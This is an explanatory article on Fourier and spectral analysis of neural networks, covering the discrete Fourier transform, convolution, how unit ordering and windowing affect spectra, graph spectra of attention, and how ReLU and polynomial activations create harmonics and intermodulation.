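# Fourier and spectral analysis of neural networks, and where nonlinear layers limit it

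## Fourier analysis and the linear systems it was built for

Fourier analysis describes a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A signal is any quantity that varies along some axis, such as air pressure over time or brightness across a photograph. Joseph Fourier introduced the method in the nineteenth century, and engineers use it to design filters for sound, radio and images. Machine-learning researchers apply it to the functions that neural networks learn from data and to the values that the networks compute internally.

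Fourier analysis gives guarantees for linear, shift-invariant systems. A neural network alternates between operations that are linear and shift-invariant, or nearly so, and operations that are not.

### The discrete Fourier transform

A computer holds a signal as a list of N numbers, x(0), x(1) and so on up to x(N − 1), taken at equal steps. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) turns this list into another list of N numbers, one for each frequency k, where k counts the full cycles that a wave completes over the N samples. IEEE's *Discrete Fourier Transform* gives the formula as

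X(k) = sum over n from 0 to N − 1 of x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N).

The exponential combines a cosine and a sine: e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ, where i is the square root of −1. So for each k the formula multiplies the signal, sample by sample, by a cosine and a sine of k cycles, and adds up the products. The products add up to a large total where the signal rises and falls in step with the wave, and positive and negative products cancel where it does not. X(k) is a complex number, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. Its distance from the origin gives the amplitude (how large the wave is) and its angle gives the phase (how far the wave has shifted along the axis).

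For the four samples 3, 1, 1, 3, every factor at k = 0 is 1, so X(0) = 8. At k = 1 the factors are 1, −i, −1 and i, so X(1) = 3 − i − 1 + 3i = 2 + 2i. The same arithmetic gives X(2) = 0 and X(3) = 2 − 2i. Dividing X(0) by the number of samples gives 2, the average of the signal, which engineers call the DC component. X(1) and X(3) together describe one wave, because on four samples a wave of three cycles passes through the same points as a wave of one cycle running backwards. Its amplitude is √2, about 1.41, and its phase is 45 degrees. The signal is therefore 2 + √2 · cos(90°n + 45°), which gives 3, 1, 1, 3 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3.

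The list of amplitudes and phases is the spectrum of the signal, and an inverse transform recovers the samples from it exactly. MathPages' *Discrete Fourier Transforms* defines the power spectrum as the squared amplitude at each frequency, which leaves out the phases. With the raw DFT values of the example, the power spectrum is 64, 8, 0, 8. These add up to 80, which is N = 4 times the sum of the squared samples, 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. This relation, Parseval's theorem, holds for every signal and makes it possible to calculate the share of a signal's power at a given frequency. Because the power spectrum leaves out the phases, different signals can have the same one, as 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, 1, 1, 3 do. Most software returns X(k) without dividing by N, so the heights of two peaks are comparable only if both analyses used the same convention.

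Samples can represent a signal's frequencies only up to a limit. *The Sampling Theorem*, from an online textbook of signal processing, puts this limit at half the sampling rate, or one cycle for every two samples. Many engineers call it the Nyquist frequency, though others use the name for the sampling rate itself or for quantities tied to the highest frequency in the signal. A wave above the limit appears at a false lower frequency, an effect known as aliasing. For example, a wave of 0.95 cycles per sample produces the same samples as an inverted wave of 0.05 cycles per sample. Samples that show a frequency of 0.2 could come from a wave at 0.2, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8 or infinitely many other frequencies. If the signal also has a true component at the lower frequency, the alias adds to it, and neither can be measured correctly.

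### What a linear, shift-invariant system does to a wave

A system is any process that produces an output signal from an input signal. *Linear Systems*, a chapter of The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing, defines three properties a system can have. A system is homogeneous if multiplying the input by a constant multiplies the output by the same constant. It is additive if the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. It is shift-invariant if shifting the input along the axis shifts the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. A system is linear if it is homogeneous and additive, and most signal processing also requires shift invariance. A resistor whose input is voltage and whose output is the power it gives off as heat is not homogeneous, because doubling the voltage quadruples the power.

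Frequencies are meaningful in engineering because a wave passing through a system with all three properties keeps its frequency, changing at most in amplitude and phase, and because the system's response to a sum of waves is the sum of its responses to each, a principle called superposition. An engineer who has measured the gain and phase shift at every frequency (the system's frequency response) can therefore predict the output for any input.

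The reason takes a few lines. Any list of samples is a sum of single spikes, one per sample. By shift invariance, the system answers each spike with the same shape h, moved to the spike's position. By homogeneity, the height of the spike scales that shape, and by additivity the scaled shapes add up. The output is therefore

y(n) = sum over m of h(m) · x(n − m).

This operation is convolution, and people who work with images or neural networks call h the kernel. Now let the input be a pure wave, x(n) = e^(iωn), where ω is the angle by which the wave advances at each sample. Then

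y(n) = sum over m of h(m) · e^(iω(n − m)) = e^(iωn) · [sum over m of h(m) · e^(−iωm)].

The bracket does not contain n, so it is a single complex number, H(ω), that multiplies the wave. Its magnitude rescales the wave's amplitude and its angle shifts the phase. The bracket is also the Fourier transform of the kernel. Since the transform splits any input into such waves, Y(k) = H(k) · X(k) at every frequency. Convolving two signals therefore multiplies their spectra, which is the convolution theorem. The magnitudes multiply and the phases add (*Convolution via the Frequency Domain*). A square wave, by contrast, generally changes shape in a linear system.

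The DFT's waves all complete whole cycles over the N samples, so multiplying two DFTs gives a convolution in which the end of the signal wraps around to its beginning. Adding enough zeros to both signals before taking their DFTs prevents this.

The simplest useful case is a filter that averages each sample with the one before it:

y(n) = ½ · (x(n) + x(n − 1)).

Serafin, in *Introduction to digital filters*, gives the frequency response of the two-sample average as ½(1 + e^(−iω)). The rule for the sum of two cosines gives the same result. If the input is cos(ωn), the output is cos(ω/2) · cos(ωn − ω/2). This wave has the same frequency as the input, but it is half a sample late and its amplitude is multiplied by cos(ω/2), or cos(πf) if f counts cycles per sample. Smith (2007), in *Amplitude Response*, derives twice this gain for the filter without the ½. With the ½, the gain is 1 for a constant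 signal, 0.92 at an eighth of a cycle per sample, 0.71 at a quarter, and 0 at the Nyquist frequency, where neighbouring samples have opposite signs and cancel. This is a low-pass filter, meaning that it keeps slow waves and weakens fast ones.

The filter turns 3, 1, 1, 3 into 3, 2, 1, 2 if the last sample wraps round to precede the first. We can use the theorem to get the same output without any averaging. The DC component stays at 2. The wave has a frequency of a quarter of a cycle per sample, so its amplitude falls from 1.41 to 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, and the half-sample delay reduces its phase from 45 degrees to zero. The output is therefore 2 + cos(90°n), which is 3, 2, 1, 2.

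A system can respond to every single wave with a wave of the same frequency and still be nonlinear. The Guide's example is a device that measures the frequency of its input and generates a matching wave, which is roughly how the phase-locked loops in radio equipment work. Given two waves at once, the device can output only one, which shows that it is nonlinear. Tests that use one frequency at a time can therefore miss the failures of linearity that matter most in a neural network.

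### The two halves of a network layer

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another in two steps. First, every unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and adds a constant, the bias. For the whole layer, this is h = Wx + b, where x is the list of inputs and training sets the weights W and the biases b. Then the layer applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each unit's result separately. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, h), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs are the layer's activations.

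The weighted sum in a convolutional layer is a convolution, so the convolution theorem applies to it. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, wrote out such a layer in frequency terms. Their network has eleven convolutional layers and estimates how eddies too small for a coarse simulation of two-dimensional turbulence affect the larger flow. Each hidden layer produces 64 maps of 128 × 128 values, using kernels of 5 × 5 weights. To get the spectrum just before ReLU, one pads each kernel with zeros to the size of the map, multiplies its spectrum by that of the incoming map, sums these products over all incoming maps, and adds the bias. The bias has the same value at every point of a map, so it affects only frequency zero. A bias does break homogeneity, but it is usually treated as a second input, which leaves ReLU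 as the only nonlinear step. The network has no pooling layers, which shrink a map by keeping the largest value in each small patch, and Subel and colleagues warn that their analysis of kernels might need changes for networks that do.

In a dense layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. The layer's matrix is linear, so superposition holds, but it need not be shift-invariant, so it can turn a single wave into a mixture of frequencies even without an activation function. For example, a 4 × 4 matrix that keeps the first and third entries of a list and sets the second and fourth to zero turns the constant signal 1, 1, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant of ½ plus a wave of amplitude ½ at the Nyquist frequency. N complex numbers describe what a convolution on N samples, with wrap-around, does to every frequency. A general matrix requires N × N, because each input frequency may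 contribute to every output frequency.

This mixing concerns waves that run across the entries the matrix multiplies, but often the wave runs along something else. Many language models apply the same dense matrix separately at each position of a text, so each output unit's curve along the text is a weighted sum of the input units' curves. Adding waves of one frequency gives a wave of that frequency (or nothing, if they cancel), so the matrix creates no new frequencies along the text.

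ReLU is shift-invariant but not additive, the reverse of the dense matrix. It treats every position alike, but inputs of 1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and 0, which add to 1, while the sum of the inputs gives 0. ReLU can therefore create waves at multiples of the input frequencies (harmonics) and at their sums and differences (intermodulation). Without activation functions, the layers of a convolutional network would collapse into a single set of filters, and one could calculate their frequency responses by multiplying and adding. With ReLU between the layers, that calculation no longer works.

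The Guide offers only one general strategy for nonlinear systems, which is to make them resemble linear ones. One standard way is to keep the signals small, which works for a transistor because its response curve looks straight at close range. This fails for ReLU around zero, where the corner is just as sharp at any magnification. ReLU acts linearly on a signal only when the values stay on one side of zero, for instance because a bias holds them there.

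Researchers still want frequency descriptions of networks, in part because raw weights are hard to read. Subel and colleagues could draw no physical meaning from their kernels as grids of numbers, but they could identify low-pass, band-pass and high-pass filters from the kernels' spectra. A spectrum also describes a network and its data in the same terms, so researchers can ask whether the network responds to the scales or repeating patterns in the data.

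### Fourier spectra and matrix spectra

The word "spectral" has a second meaning in the study of neural networks. In linear algebra, the spectrum of a matrix is the set of its eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the matrix scales vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Many writers extend the word to singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions. The "spectral norm" of a weight matrix, for example, is its largest singular value, and its definition doesn't involve frequency.

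The shared name has a real basis in one case, convolution with wrap-around, where the waves are the eigenvectors and the values of the frequency response are the eigenvalues. For example, the averaging filter written as a 4 × 4 matrix has singular values of 1, 0.71, 0.71 and 0, which are its gains at the four DFT frequencies.

This link does not hold for other matrices. The matrix that keeps the first and third entries of a four-entry list and zeroes the rest has singular values 1, 1, 0, 0, and so does the matrix that keeps the first and second. But the first matrix turns a constant signal into a constant plus a wave at the Nyquist frequency, while the second turns it into a constant plus a wave of one cycle. Similarly, reordering the units of a layer leaves the singular values of the weight matrix unchanged but can completely change the Fourier spectrum of the weights along the list of units.

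## Choosing what to transform and computing the spectrum

A Fourier transform takes an ordered list of numbers, and a neural network contains many such lists. The first step is therefore to choose the axis, which is the quantity that increases from one entry to the next.

### Four kinds of frequency

Most published work uses one of the four axes below. In the table, a feature map is the grid of values that one channel of a convolutional layer produces, a token is a word or part of a word, and an embedding is the list of numbers that a model stores for a token.

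| Kind | What increases along the axis | What one transforms | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-space frequency | Distance, as the whole input moves in one direction | The network's output | Does training fit the slow variations of a function before the fast ones? |
| Spatial frequency | Position within one image or feature map | Pixels, kernel weights or activations | Does a layer keep fine texture or blur it? |
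| Position frequency | Token position within one text | A unit's activations | Do activations change from word to word or drift over paragraphs? |
| Value frequency | The number represented: 0, 1, 2 and so on | Embeddings, weights or activations | Does the network represent numbers by periodic functions? |

For input-space frequency, one evaluates the network at equally spaced points x + tv along a direction v from an input x, then transforms the outputs. For spatial frequency, *Style Spectroscope* (2022) applies a two-dimensional DFT to each channel, so every wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency. *Fourier Transformer* (2023) transforms each unit's activations along the tokens of a text. For value frequency, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studies a small network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.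 It arranges the embeddings of the numbers as rows in numerical order, transforms each column, and combines the columns into one strength per frequency. Only six frequencies had more than negligible strength. If an activation depends on two numbers, one can transform along both, as *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) does.

A network can have a low spatial frequency in its output but oscillate rapidly as its input changes, or the reverse. A layer that computes ½(x(n) − x(n − 1)), half the difference between neighbouring pixels, is linear, so its output never oscillates as the image moves along a straight line in input space. But its gain at spatial frequency f is sin(πf), which is largest at the Nyquist frequency, so it favours the finest detail. A network that computes the average brightness m of an image and fills its output map with the value sin(100m)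 produces a uniform map, whose only spatial frequency is zero, but the map's value oscillates rapidly as the image brightens.

Position and value frequency can differ in the same way. Suppose a unit in a language model has activation 1 on even numbers and −1 on odd ones. Its value frequency is as high as possible, but its activation is constant along the text "2 4 6 8", with one token per number. A claim that a network "prefers low frequencies" therefore means little unless it specifies the axis along which frequency is measured.

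### The order of the entries

Unlike pixels, tokens and integers, the units of a hidden layer have no order independent of the network, so a spectrum computed across them can depend on how they are listed. Suppose eight units have activations 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1. The DFT puts 85% of the power at one cycle over the eight units, the lowest nonzero frequency, and 15% at three cycles. Reordering the same units to give 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 moves all the power to four cycles, the highest frequency. The order 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1 puts it all at two cycles.

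The network computes the same function in all three cases. If unit j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weights a_j, the next layer receives the sum over j of a_j · σ(w_j · x + b_j), where σ is the activation function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) points out that reordering the units, while keeping each unit's weights and bias together, only reorders the terms of this sum. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) states that the channels of a convolutional network can also be reordered, though the positions within each channel cannot.

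An inequality from Ji, Li and Feng (2026), in *Breaking the Periodicity Assumption*, shows how the order controls the spectrum. For a single list it reads

|X(k)| ≤ C / (2 sin(πk/N)),

where C adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring entries, counting the last and first as neighbours. In the first order above, C is 4, which limits |X(4)| to 2. In the alternating order C is 16 and the limit is 8, which the spectrum reaches. After a random shuffle, neighbours are no more alike than any other pair, and every nonzero frequency has the same expected power, whatever the values.

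Ji and colleagues studied clustering methods that apply the fast Fourier transform (FFT, the standard algorithm for the DFT) along the list of samples. Benchmark files often list samples class by class, so neighbouring samples resemble each other. The methods benefit from this order, which real data would not have. On a shuffled benchmark, one method reached 47% accuracy with the FFT and 74% with a transform that does not depend on the order.

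A model's vocabulary has the same problem, since a token's index is only an identifier, as *Phase Structure in Rotary Attention* (2026) notes. Value frequency works because the analyst selects the number tokens and sorts them by value. Even then, numerical order may be the wrong order. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) found clear peaks in the embeddings of networks trained on modular addition and multiplication but weaker ones for modular division, and interpreted this as a sign that periodic encoding has limits. The choice of order could also contribute to the weaker peaks. Modulo 7, the list 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 contains the successive powers of 3, so multiplying or dividing by 3 moves one step along it. A network's embeddings could be periodic along this list but show no clear peak in numerical order.

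An analyst can sometimes construct an order when the data has none. *Smooth Inliers, Erratic Outliers* (2026), a paper on matching points between two photographs, clusters the points before transforming them and proves that their input order does not affect the result.

### Spectra along the hidden dimension

Several papers nevertheless transform along the hidden dimension, the list of units or channels in a layer. Tian, Xu and Li (2025) are the most careful about what such a transform means, in *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*. They took the last-layer activations of vision transformers, which process an image as a list of patches, and transformed each patch's activations along the channels. Counting from the first frequency, they needed about 50% of the DFT's entries to reach 50% of the power, and about 90% to reach 90%. They concluded that each patch spreads its information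 over most of the channels. They also noted that channels have no physical order, and showed that 100 random reorderings barely changed the averaged curve of cumulative power.

The curve does not support their conclusion. Any activations in an arbitrary order give a near-diagonal line on average, once the mean is small. The curve's value at the halfway point is nearly fixed in advance, because the DFT of real numbers is mirror-symmetric and its two halves hold equal power apart from the mean. A patch that used only one channel would give the same diagonal, because a single spike has equal power at every frequency. The accuracy that Tian and colleagues gained by widening the last layer of a small model is evidence that does not depend on the spectra.

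In *SpecQuant*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) transformed the weights of LLaMA-2 7B, a language model, along the input channels. They report that the lowest 20% of frequencies hold 92.3% of the energy on average. If the channels were in an arbitrary order, this band would hold the energy of the mean plus about 20% of the rest. So either the mean accounts for about 90% of the energy or neighbouring channels have similar weights. Shuffling the channels and repeating the transform would distinguish these explanations. The compression results do not depend on which one is correct. With four-bit weights and activations, LLaMA-3 8B kept an average accuracy of 64.8%, against 68.1% for the original, and fell to 33.0% without the low-frequency part. This shows that storing a few components at higher precision helps, but components from another basis could help too.

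In *FourierCompress*, Ma, Lyu and colleagues (2025) apply a two-dimensional FFT to a grid of activations, with tokens along one axis and units along the other. They keep only a block of low frequencies, which shrinks the activations 7.6-fold with an average accuracy loss below 0.3%. They justify the truncation by the smoothness of first-layer activations, which form vertical stripes because the same units are active on many tokens. The stripes explain why low frequencies suffice along the token axis, but they don't show whether neighbouring units are alike, so truncation along the unit axis needs its own control.

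*FNet* (2021) is a language model that replaces attention with Fourier transforms along both the token and hidden-unit axes. The arbitrary order of the hidden units is not a problem here, because FNet uses the transforms to mix information between tokens, not to interpret the frequencies. The network also trains with the transforms in place, so its weights can adapt to the order of the units.

### From a list to a spectrum

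After choosing the axis, one usually subtracts the mean first. In the earlier example 3, 1, 1, 3, the mean accounts for 64 of the 80 units of power, enough to make the other frequencies look nearly flat on a plot.

A trend is harder to deal with because the DFT treats the end of a list as joined to its beginning. The ramp 0, 1, 2, ..., 7 therefore contains a jump from 7 back to 0. With the mean removed, 65% of the ramp's power is at one cycle over the list and 35% is at higher frequencies, although the ramp does not oscillate. Subtracting a fitted straight line prevents this, but it also removes part of any real oscillation too slow to distinguish from a line.

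The same joint causes leakage. A wave that completes exactly 10 cycles over the list appears at a single frequency. A wave of 10.5 cycles does not line up with itself at the joint, and only about 81% of its power appears at 10 and 11 cycles. The four nearest frequencies together hold 90%, and the rest spreads across the spectrum, where it can hide weak waves or look like them.

A window reduces leakage by multiplying the list by a curve that falls to zero at both ends. With the Hann window, ½(1 − cos(2πn/N)), the four nearest frequencies hold 99.9% of the power of the windowed wave. The window also widens peaks, so a wave of exactly 10 cycles has a sixth of its power at 9 cycles and another sixth at 11. *Beyond Position* (2024) applied a Hann window and zero padding to the attention weights of language models. Padding samples the spectrum at closer intervals, but it cannot separate two waves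 that the original list was too short to separate. If the axis wraps around, as the numbers in modular addition do, the waves fit exactly and a window only widens their peaks.

The choice of basis also affects how the ends of the list are handled. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) treats the list as if its mirror image followed it, so there is no jump where the two meet. For the ramp above, a single cosine holds 99% of the power. This concentration makes the DCT useful for compression. But the DCT has no separate phase, so shifting a wave along the axis changes the size of its coefficients. The DFT is the better choice if phase matters or if the result should not depend on where a pattern starts.

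Neither transform shows where in the list something happens. In the student project *Interpreting Transformers using Spectral Analysis*, Jha, Mohanty and Garg took the DCT of a language model's activations on a 200-word hotel review, using lists of 512 entries, the model's maximum length. They found a peak at index 28, calculated a period of 8.8 tokens, and concluded that the eighth and ninth tokens, "exceptional room", were important for the classification. But a period is the distance between crests of a wave that runs through the whole list, so it can't identify particular tokens. The period should also be 2N/k, about 37 tokens here, because index k of a DCT corresponds to k half cycles over the N entries of the list.

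A wavelet transform is the better choice if location matters, because it compares the list with short waves at each position. In *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026) applied one along the depth of the network, a less common axis, to find which scales carry energy at each layer. They projected each layer's activations onto one direction to get a single number per layer. A 12-layer model gives only 13 numbers, counting the embedding, so the ends affect much of the result. The team extended the list at each end by repeating its outermost value and used no scale longer than the list.

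### Normalising and averaging

Dividing a spectrum by its total power gives each frequency's share of that power, which makes layers of different size comparable. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* similarly scales its Fourier coefficients to unit length. Both methods discard the overall strength, so a layer with tiny activations can look as periodic as one with large activations. The total power should therefore appear next to the shares.

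For real data the second half of the DFT mirrors the first, and many papers, including *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, plot only the first half. Doubling the power at every frequency except zero and Nyquist then keeps each frequency's share of the total power correct.

Texts of different lengths have different lists of frequencies, so *Beyond Position* sets its bands as fractions of the Nyquist frequency: low up to 0.25, middle up to 0.75, and high above that. The middle band is twice as wide as each of the others, so a flat spectrum would have half its power there. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) separates low from high value frequencies at a threshold of 50 and gives its reasons in an appendix. Any such boundary is a choice, so it is worth checking that a result holds with a different one.

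Averaging should come after the transform, because activations from different texts can cancel. If one text gives activations of 1, −1, 1, −1 and another gives −1, 1, −1, 1, their average is zero, even though each sequence has all its power at the Nyquist frequency. *Fourier Transformer* avoids this by transforming every hidden dimension separately and averaging the amplitudes. A few units with very large activations can still dominate the average unless each unit is normalised first.

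### Signals on a graph

Some data have neighbours but no natural order along a line. In a transformer, attention gives every pair of tokens a weight, which sets how much one token's activations contribute to the other's. A graph can describe these relationships, with tokens as nodes and a weight W_ij on the edge between nodes i and j.

The graph Laplacian is the matrix L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix with each node's total weight. For a signal x with one value per node,

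xᵀLx = sum over edges of W_ij · (x_i − x_j)².

This quantity, the Dirichlet energy, is small if strongly connected nodes have similar values. The eigenvectors of L replace waves, and their eigenvalues replace frequencies. An eigenvector with a small eigenvalue varies slowly across the graph. The graph Fourier transform, x̂ = Uᵀx, projects x onto these eigenvectors, which are the columns of U. If the graph is a ring with equal weights, the eigenvectors can be chosen as the DFT's waves, and if it is a chain, they are the DCT's cosines.

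Four tokens with activations 1, −1, 1, −1 have a Dirichlet energy of 12 along a chain with weights of 1. Dividing by the sum of squares, 4, gives an average eigenvalue of 3, close to the chain's maximum of 3.41. If attention instead joins the first token to the third and the second to the fourth with weight 1, and the second to the third with weight 0.1, the average eigenvalue is 0.1, so the signal that was nearly as rough as possible along the text is smooth on this graph.

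Renumbering the nodes renumbers the eigenvectors in the same way and does not change the coefficients, apart from arbitrary signs and some freedom if eigenvalues repeat. This is why Ji and colleagues could use the transform on shuffled samples. Their results depended heavily on the graph. The method that scored 47% with the FFT scored 70% with a simple nearest-neighbour graph, 74% with a learned one, and 100% with an ideal graph built as an upper limit. Building the graph from the same activations that are then transformed guarantees some smoothness.

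Attention also has a direction, since one token can attend to another that doesn't attend back. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) averages the two directions to get a symmetric matrix, and uses the resulting spectra to look for factual errors. The graph changes with every text and layer, so the fifth eigenvector in one text may not resemble the fifth in another. Comparisons between texts therefore have to rely on summaries such as the Dirichlet energy.

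### Baselines

A spectrum is hard to interpret without knowing what it would look like if the hypothesis were false. The simplest baseline is a flat spectrum. Compared with it, the results of Jha and colleagues show an excess of low frequencies, although they concluded that word-level information dominates because the highest of their five frequency bands had the largest share. That band contains 382 of the 512 frequencies, so a flat spectrum would put 75% there, but they found 67% in the first layer and 47% in the last. The lowest band contains only two frequencies, or 0.4% of the total, but its share rose from 5% to 19%.

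Three other baselines require computation:

- **Shuffled order.** Shuffling the entries keeps every value and destroys the order. If the spectrum stays the same, it contains no information about the axis.
- **An untrained network.** Architecture alone can shape a spectrum. In an untrained transformer the attention weights are often nearly equal, so attention averages over many tokens, and averaging is a low-pass operation.
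- **The raw data.** A network may simply pass on frequencies that were in its input. Photographs are strongest at low spatial frequencies, and counts of number tokens in ordinary text have spectral spikes of their own.

*Fourier Transformer* illustrates the last two. It found that word embeddings have a nearly flat spectrum, with some spikes at low frequencies, and that the spectrum becomes more concentrated at low frequencies in deeper layers. *FreqKV* (2025) found the same trend in LLaMA-2-7B, in the key and value vectors that attention computes for each token. Because the embedding spectrum is nearly flat, the concentration probably did not come directly from the embeddings. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model would help show whether training produced it.

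### A procedure

1. Write down the question and the axis it refers to. Check that the axis has an order that exists independently of the numbering in the software. If there are only pairwise connections, use a graph.
2. Sample the axis evenly, finely enough to avoid aliasing. Leave out padding tokens.
3. Subtract the mean and record it. Plot the list, and subtract a straight line if there is an obvious trend.
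4. Use the DFT by default, with a Hann window unless the axis wraps around. Use the DCT for compression and wavelets for location.
5. Transform each unit and each input separately. Convert to power, fold the two halves together, divide by the total, and only then average. Report the spread as well.
6. Repeat the same steps on shuffled data, on an untrained network and on the raw input, and plot all the curves together.
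7. Change the window and the band boundaries, and keep only the findings that survive.

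## What a nonlinear layer does to a spectrum

A convolution rescales each wave in a signal separately. An activation function makes the waves interact, so the output can contain frequencies that the input does not. Squaring is the simplest case, because it multiplies the signal by itself.

### Products of signals

Write two signals as sums of waves, x(t) = sum over m of a_m · e^(imt) and y(t) = sum over n of b_n · e^(int). Their product pairs every wave in x with every wave in y, and each pair gives a_m · b_n · e^(i(m + n)t), a wave at the sum of the two frequencies. Adding up the pairs that land on frequency k gives

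coefficient of xy at k = sum over m of a_m · b_(k − m).

This is a convolution of the two spectra. The convolution theorem therefore also works in reverse: multiplying two signals convolves their spectra.

A cosine of frequency w has one component at w and one at −w, so products of cosines contain differences of frequencies as well as sums. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, give the example of squaring two cosines:

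(cos(w₁t) + cos(w₂t))² = 1 + ½cos(2w₁t) + ½cos(2w₂t) + cos((w₁ + w₂)t) + cos((w₁ − w₂)t).

Squaring the sum of two waves with amplitude 1 and frequencies 3 and 5 gives an output with an average of 1 and waves at 2, 6, 8 and 10, with amplitudes of 1, ½, 1 and ½. Nothing remains at 3 or 5. The waves at 6 and 10 are second harmonics, which each input would produce on its own. The waves at 2 and 8 come from intermodulation and appear only when both inputs are present.

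Each further multiplication extends the spectrum. If the highest frequency in x is M, then x² reaches 2M and x^d reaches dM. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a polynomial activation function of degree d always reaches dM. Nothing can cancel the component at dM, because it arises only when all d factors supply the top frequency. With L such layers and convolutions between them, the top frequency becomes d^L · M, or 1,024M for ten squaring layers, unless a convolution has zero gain at the top frequency it receives.

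This result gives the highest frequency the spectrum can reach, but not the power at that frequency. Squaring cos u three times gives a top harmonic at 8u with an amplitude of only 0.008, and after ten squarings the top harmonic's amplitude is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. If the input is 2cos u instead, the top harmonic has an amplitude of 2 at every depth. Li and colleagues' formula for the top harmonic's power contains the input amplitude and the gain of every convolution, most of them raised to large powers, so small changes in a layer can have very large effects on that power.

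### The exact spectrum of a rectified wave

ReLU is not a polynomial, but its effect on a single wave has an exact formula. ReLU(cos u) equals cos u while u is between −π/2 and π/2, and zero for the rest of the cycle. For k ≥ 2, the coefficient of cos(ku) in the output is

c_k = (1/π) · ∫ cos u · cos(ku) du, from −π/2 to π/2, = −2cos(kπ/2) / (π(k² − 1)).

The factor cos(kπ/2) is zero for odd k, so every harmonic is an even one. For k = 1 the integral gives ½, and the average of the output is 1/π. The series is therefore

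ReLU(cos u) = 1/π + (1/2)cos u + (2/(3π))cos 2u − (2/(15π))cos 4u + (2/(35π))cos 6u − ...

| Component | Amplitude | Share of output power |
|---|---|---|
| DC | 0.318 | 40.5% |
| u | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 2u | 0.212 | 9.0% |
| 4u | 0.042 | 0.36% |
| 6u | 0.018 | 0.07% |
| All higher harmonics | | 0.04% |

Watanabe and Wolf (2020) computed the DFT of a rectified sine wave in *Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU*. With four cycles over 100 samples, the output had a DC component, a weaker wave at the original frequency of 4, and new waves at 8, 16, 24 and so on. With 40 cycles, the second harmonic was above the Nyquist frequency, so it appeared as a false lower frequency.

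Unlike a polynomial, ReLU turns a sine wave into a signal with infinitely many harmonics. Because ReLU has a corner at zero, the amplitude of the kth harmonic falls roughly as 1/k². The share of power at each harmonic doesn't depend on the size of the input, because multiplying a signal by a positive constant has the same effect before ReLU as after it.

The ReLU of a sum of two waves can also be computed exactly. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and cos u + cos v equals 2cos((u + v)/2) · cos((u − v)/2), so the absolute value of the sum is twice the product of two rectified waves whose series are known. If no combinations of the two frequencies coincide, multiplying the series gives a DC component of 0.405, waves of 0.5 at u and v, waves of 0.270 at u + v and u − v, and waves of 0.090 at 2u and 2v, followed by smaller terms. Adding the second wave reduces the second harmonic of the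 first from 0.212 to 0.090, and the largest new waves are now the intermodulation terms at u + v and u − v.

### Why an output peak has no single source

The output's power spectrum can depend on the phases of the input, which the input's power spectrum omits. Take the activation function y = x + x² and the input x = cos u + cos(2u + p), where p is a phase shift. Expanding the square gives

y = 1 + [cos u + cos(u + p)] + [cos(2u + p) + ½cos 2u] + cos(3u + p) + ½cos(4u + 2p).

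The output at frequency u combines the original wave with intermodulation between the inputs at u and 2u, whose difference frequency is 2u − u = u. These two parts add at p = 0 and cancel at p = 180°.

| Phase shift p | DC | u | 2u | 3u | 4u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two inputs have the same power spectrum, with an amplitude of 1 at both u and 2u, but the output's total power is 4.75 when p = 0 and 1.75 when p = 180°. ReLU has a weaker version of the same effect. For the same inputs, the amplitude of its output at u is 0.75 when p = 0 and 0.25 when p = 180°.

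The phases of the input components affect the output amplitudes whenever the layer produces the same frequency in more than one way. This is usual in a DFT, because all frequencies are whole multiples of one cycle over the list, so their sums and differences fall on frequencies already in the spectrum. The bispectrum, covered in a later section, measures these phase relations.

Three habits from analyzing linear systems fail as a result. One is assigning each input frequency a share of the output. At p = 0, removing the input wave at 2u reduces the output at u from 2 to 1, and removing the wave at u reduces it to 0. These losses add up to 3, more than the original amplitude of 2. At p = 180°, removing the wave at 2u raises the output at u from 0 to 1. An experiment that removes one frequency and records the change is still valid, but its result holds only when the other waves are present.

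A fixed gain at each frequency generally can't describe a nonlinear layer, because the layer's effect can depend on the input's amplitude. If the input to y = x + x² is a · cos u, the second harmonic has an amplitude of a²/2, so doubling the input quadruples it. ReLU avoids this dependence on amplitude only if its bias is zero. With a bias of −1, it blocks a wave of amplitude 1, but its gain at the input frequency is 0.20 for a wave of amplitude 2 and 0.34 for a wave of amplitude 4. The bias also adds odd harmonics above the first, such as a wave of amplitude 0.14 at 3u when the input amplitude is 2.

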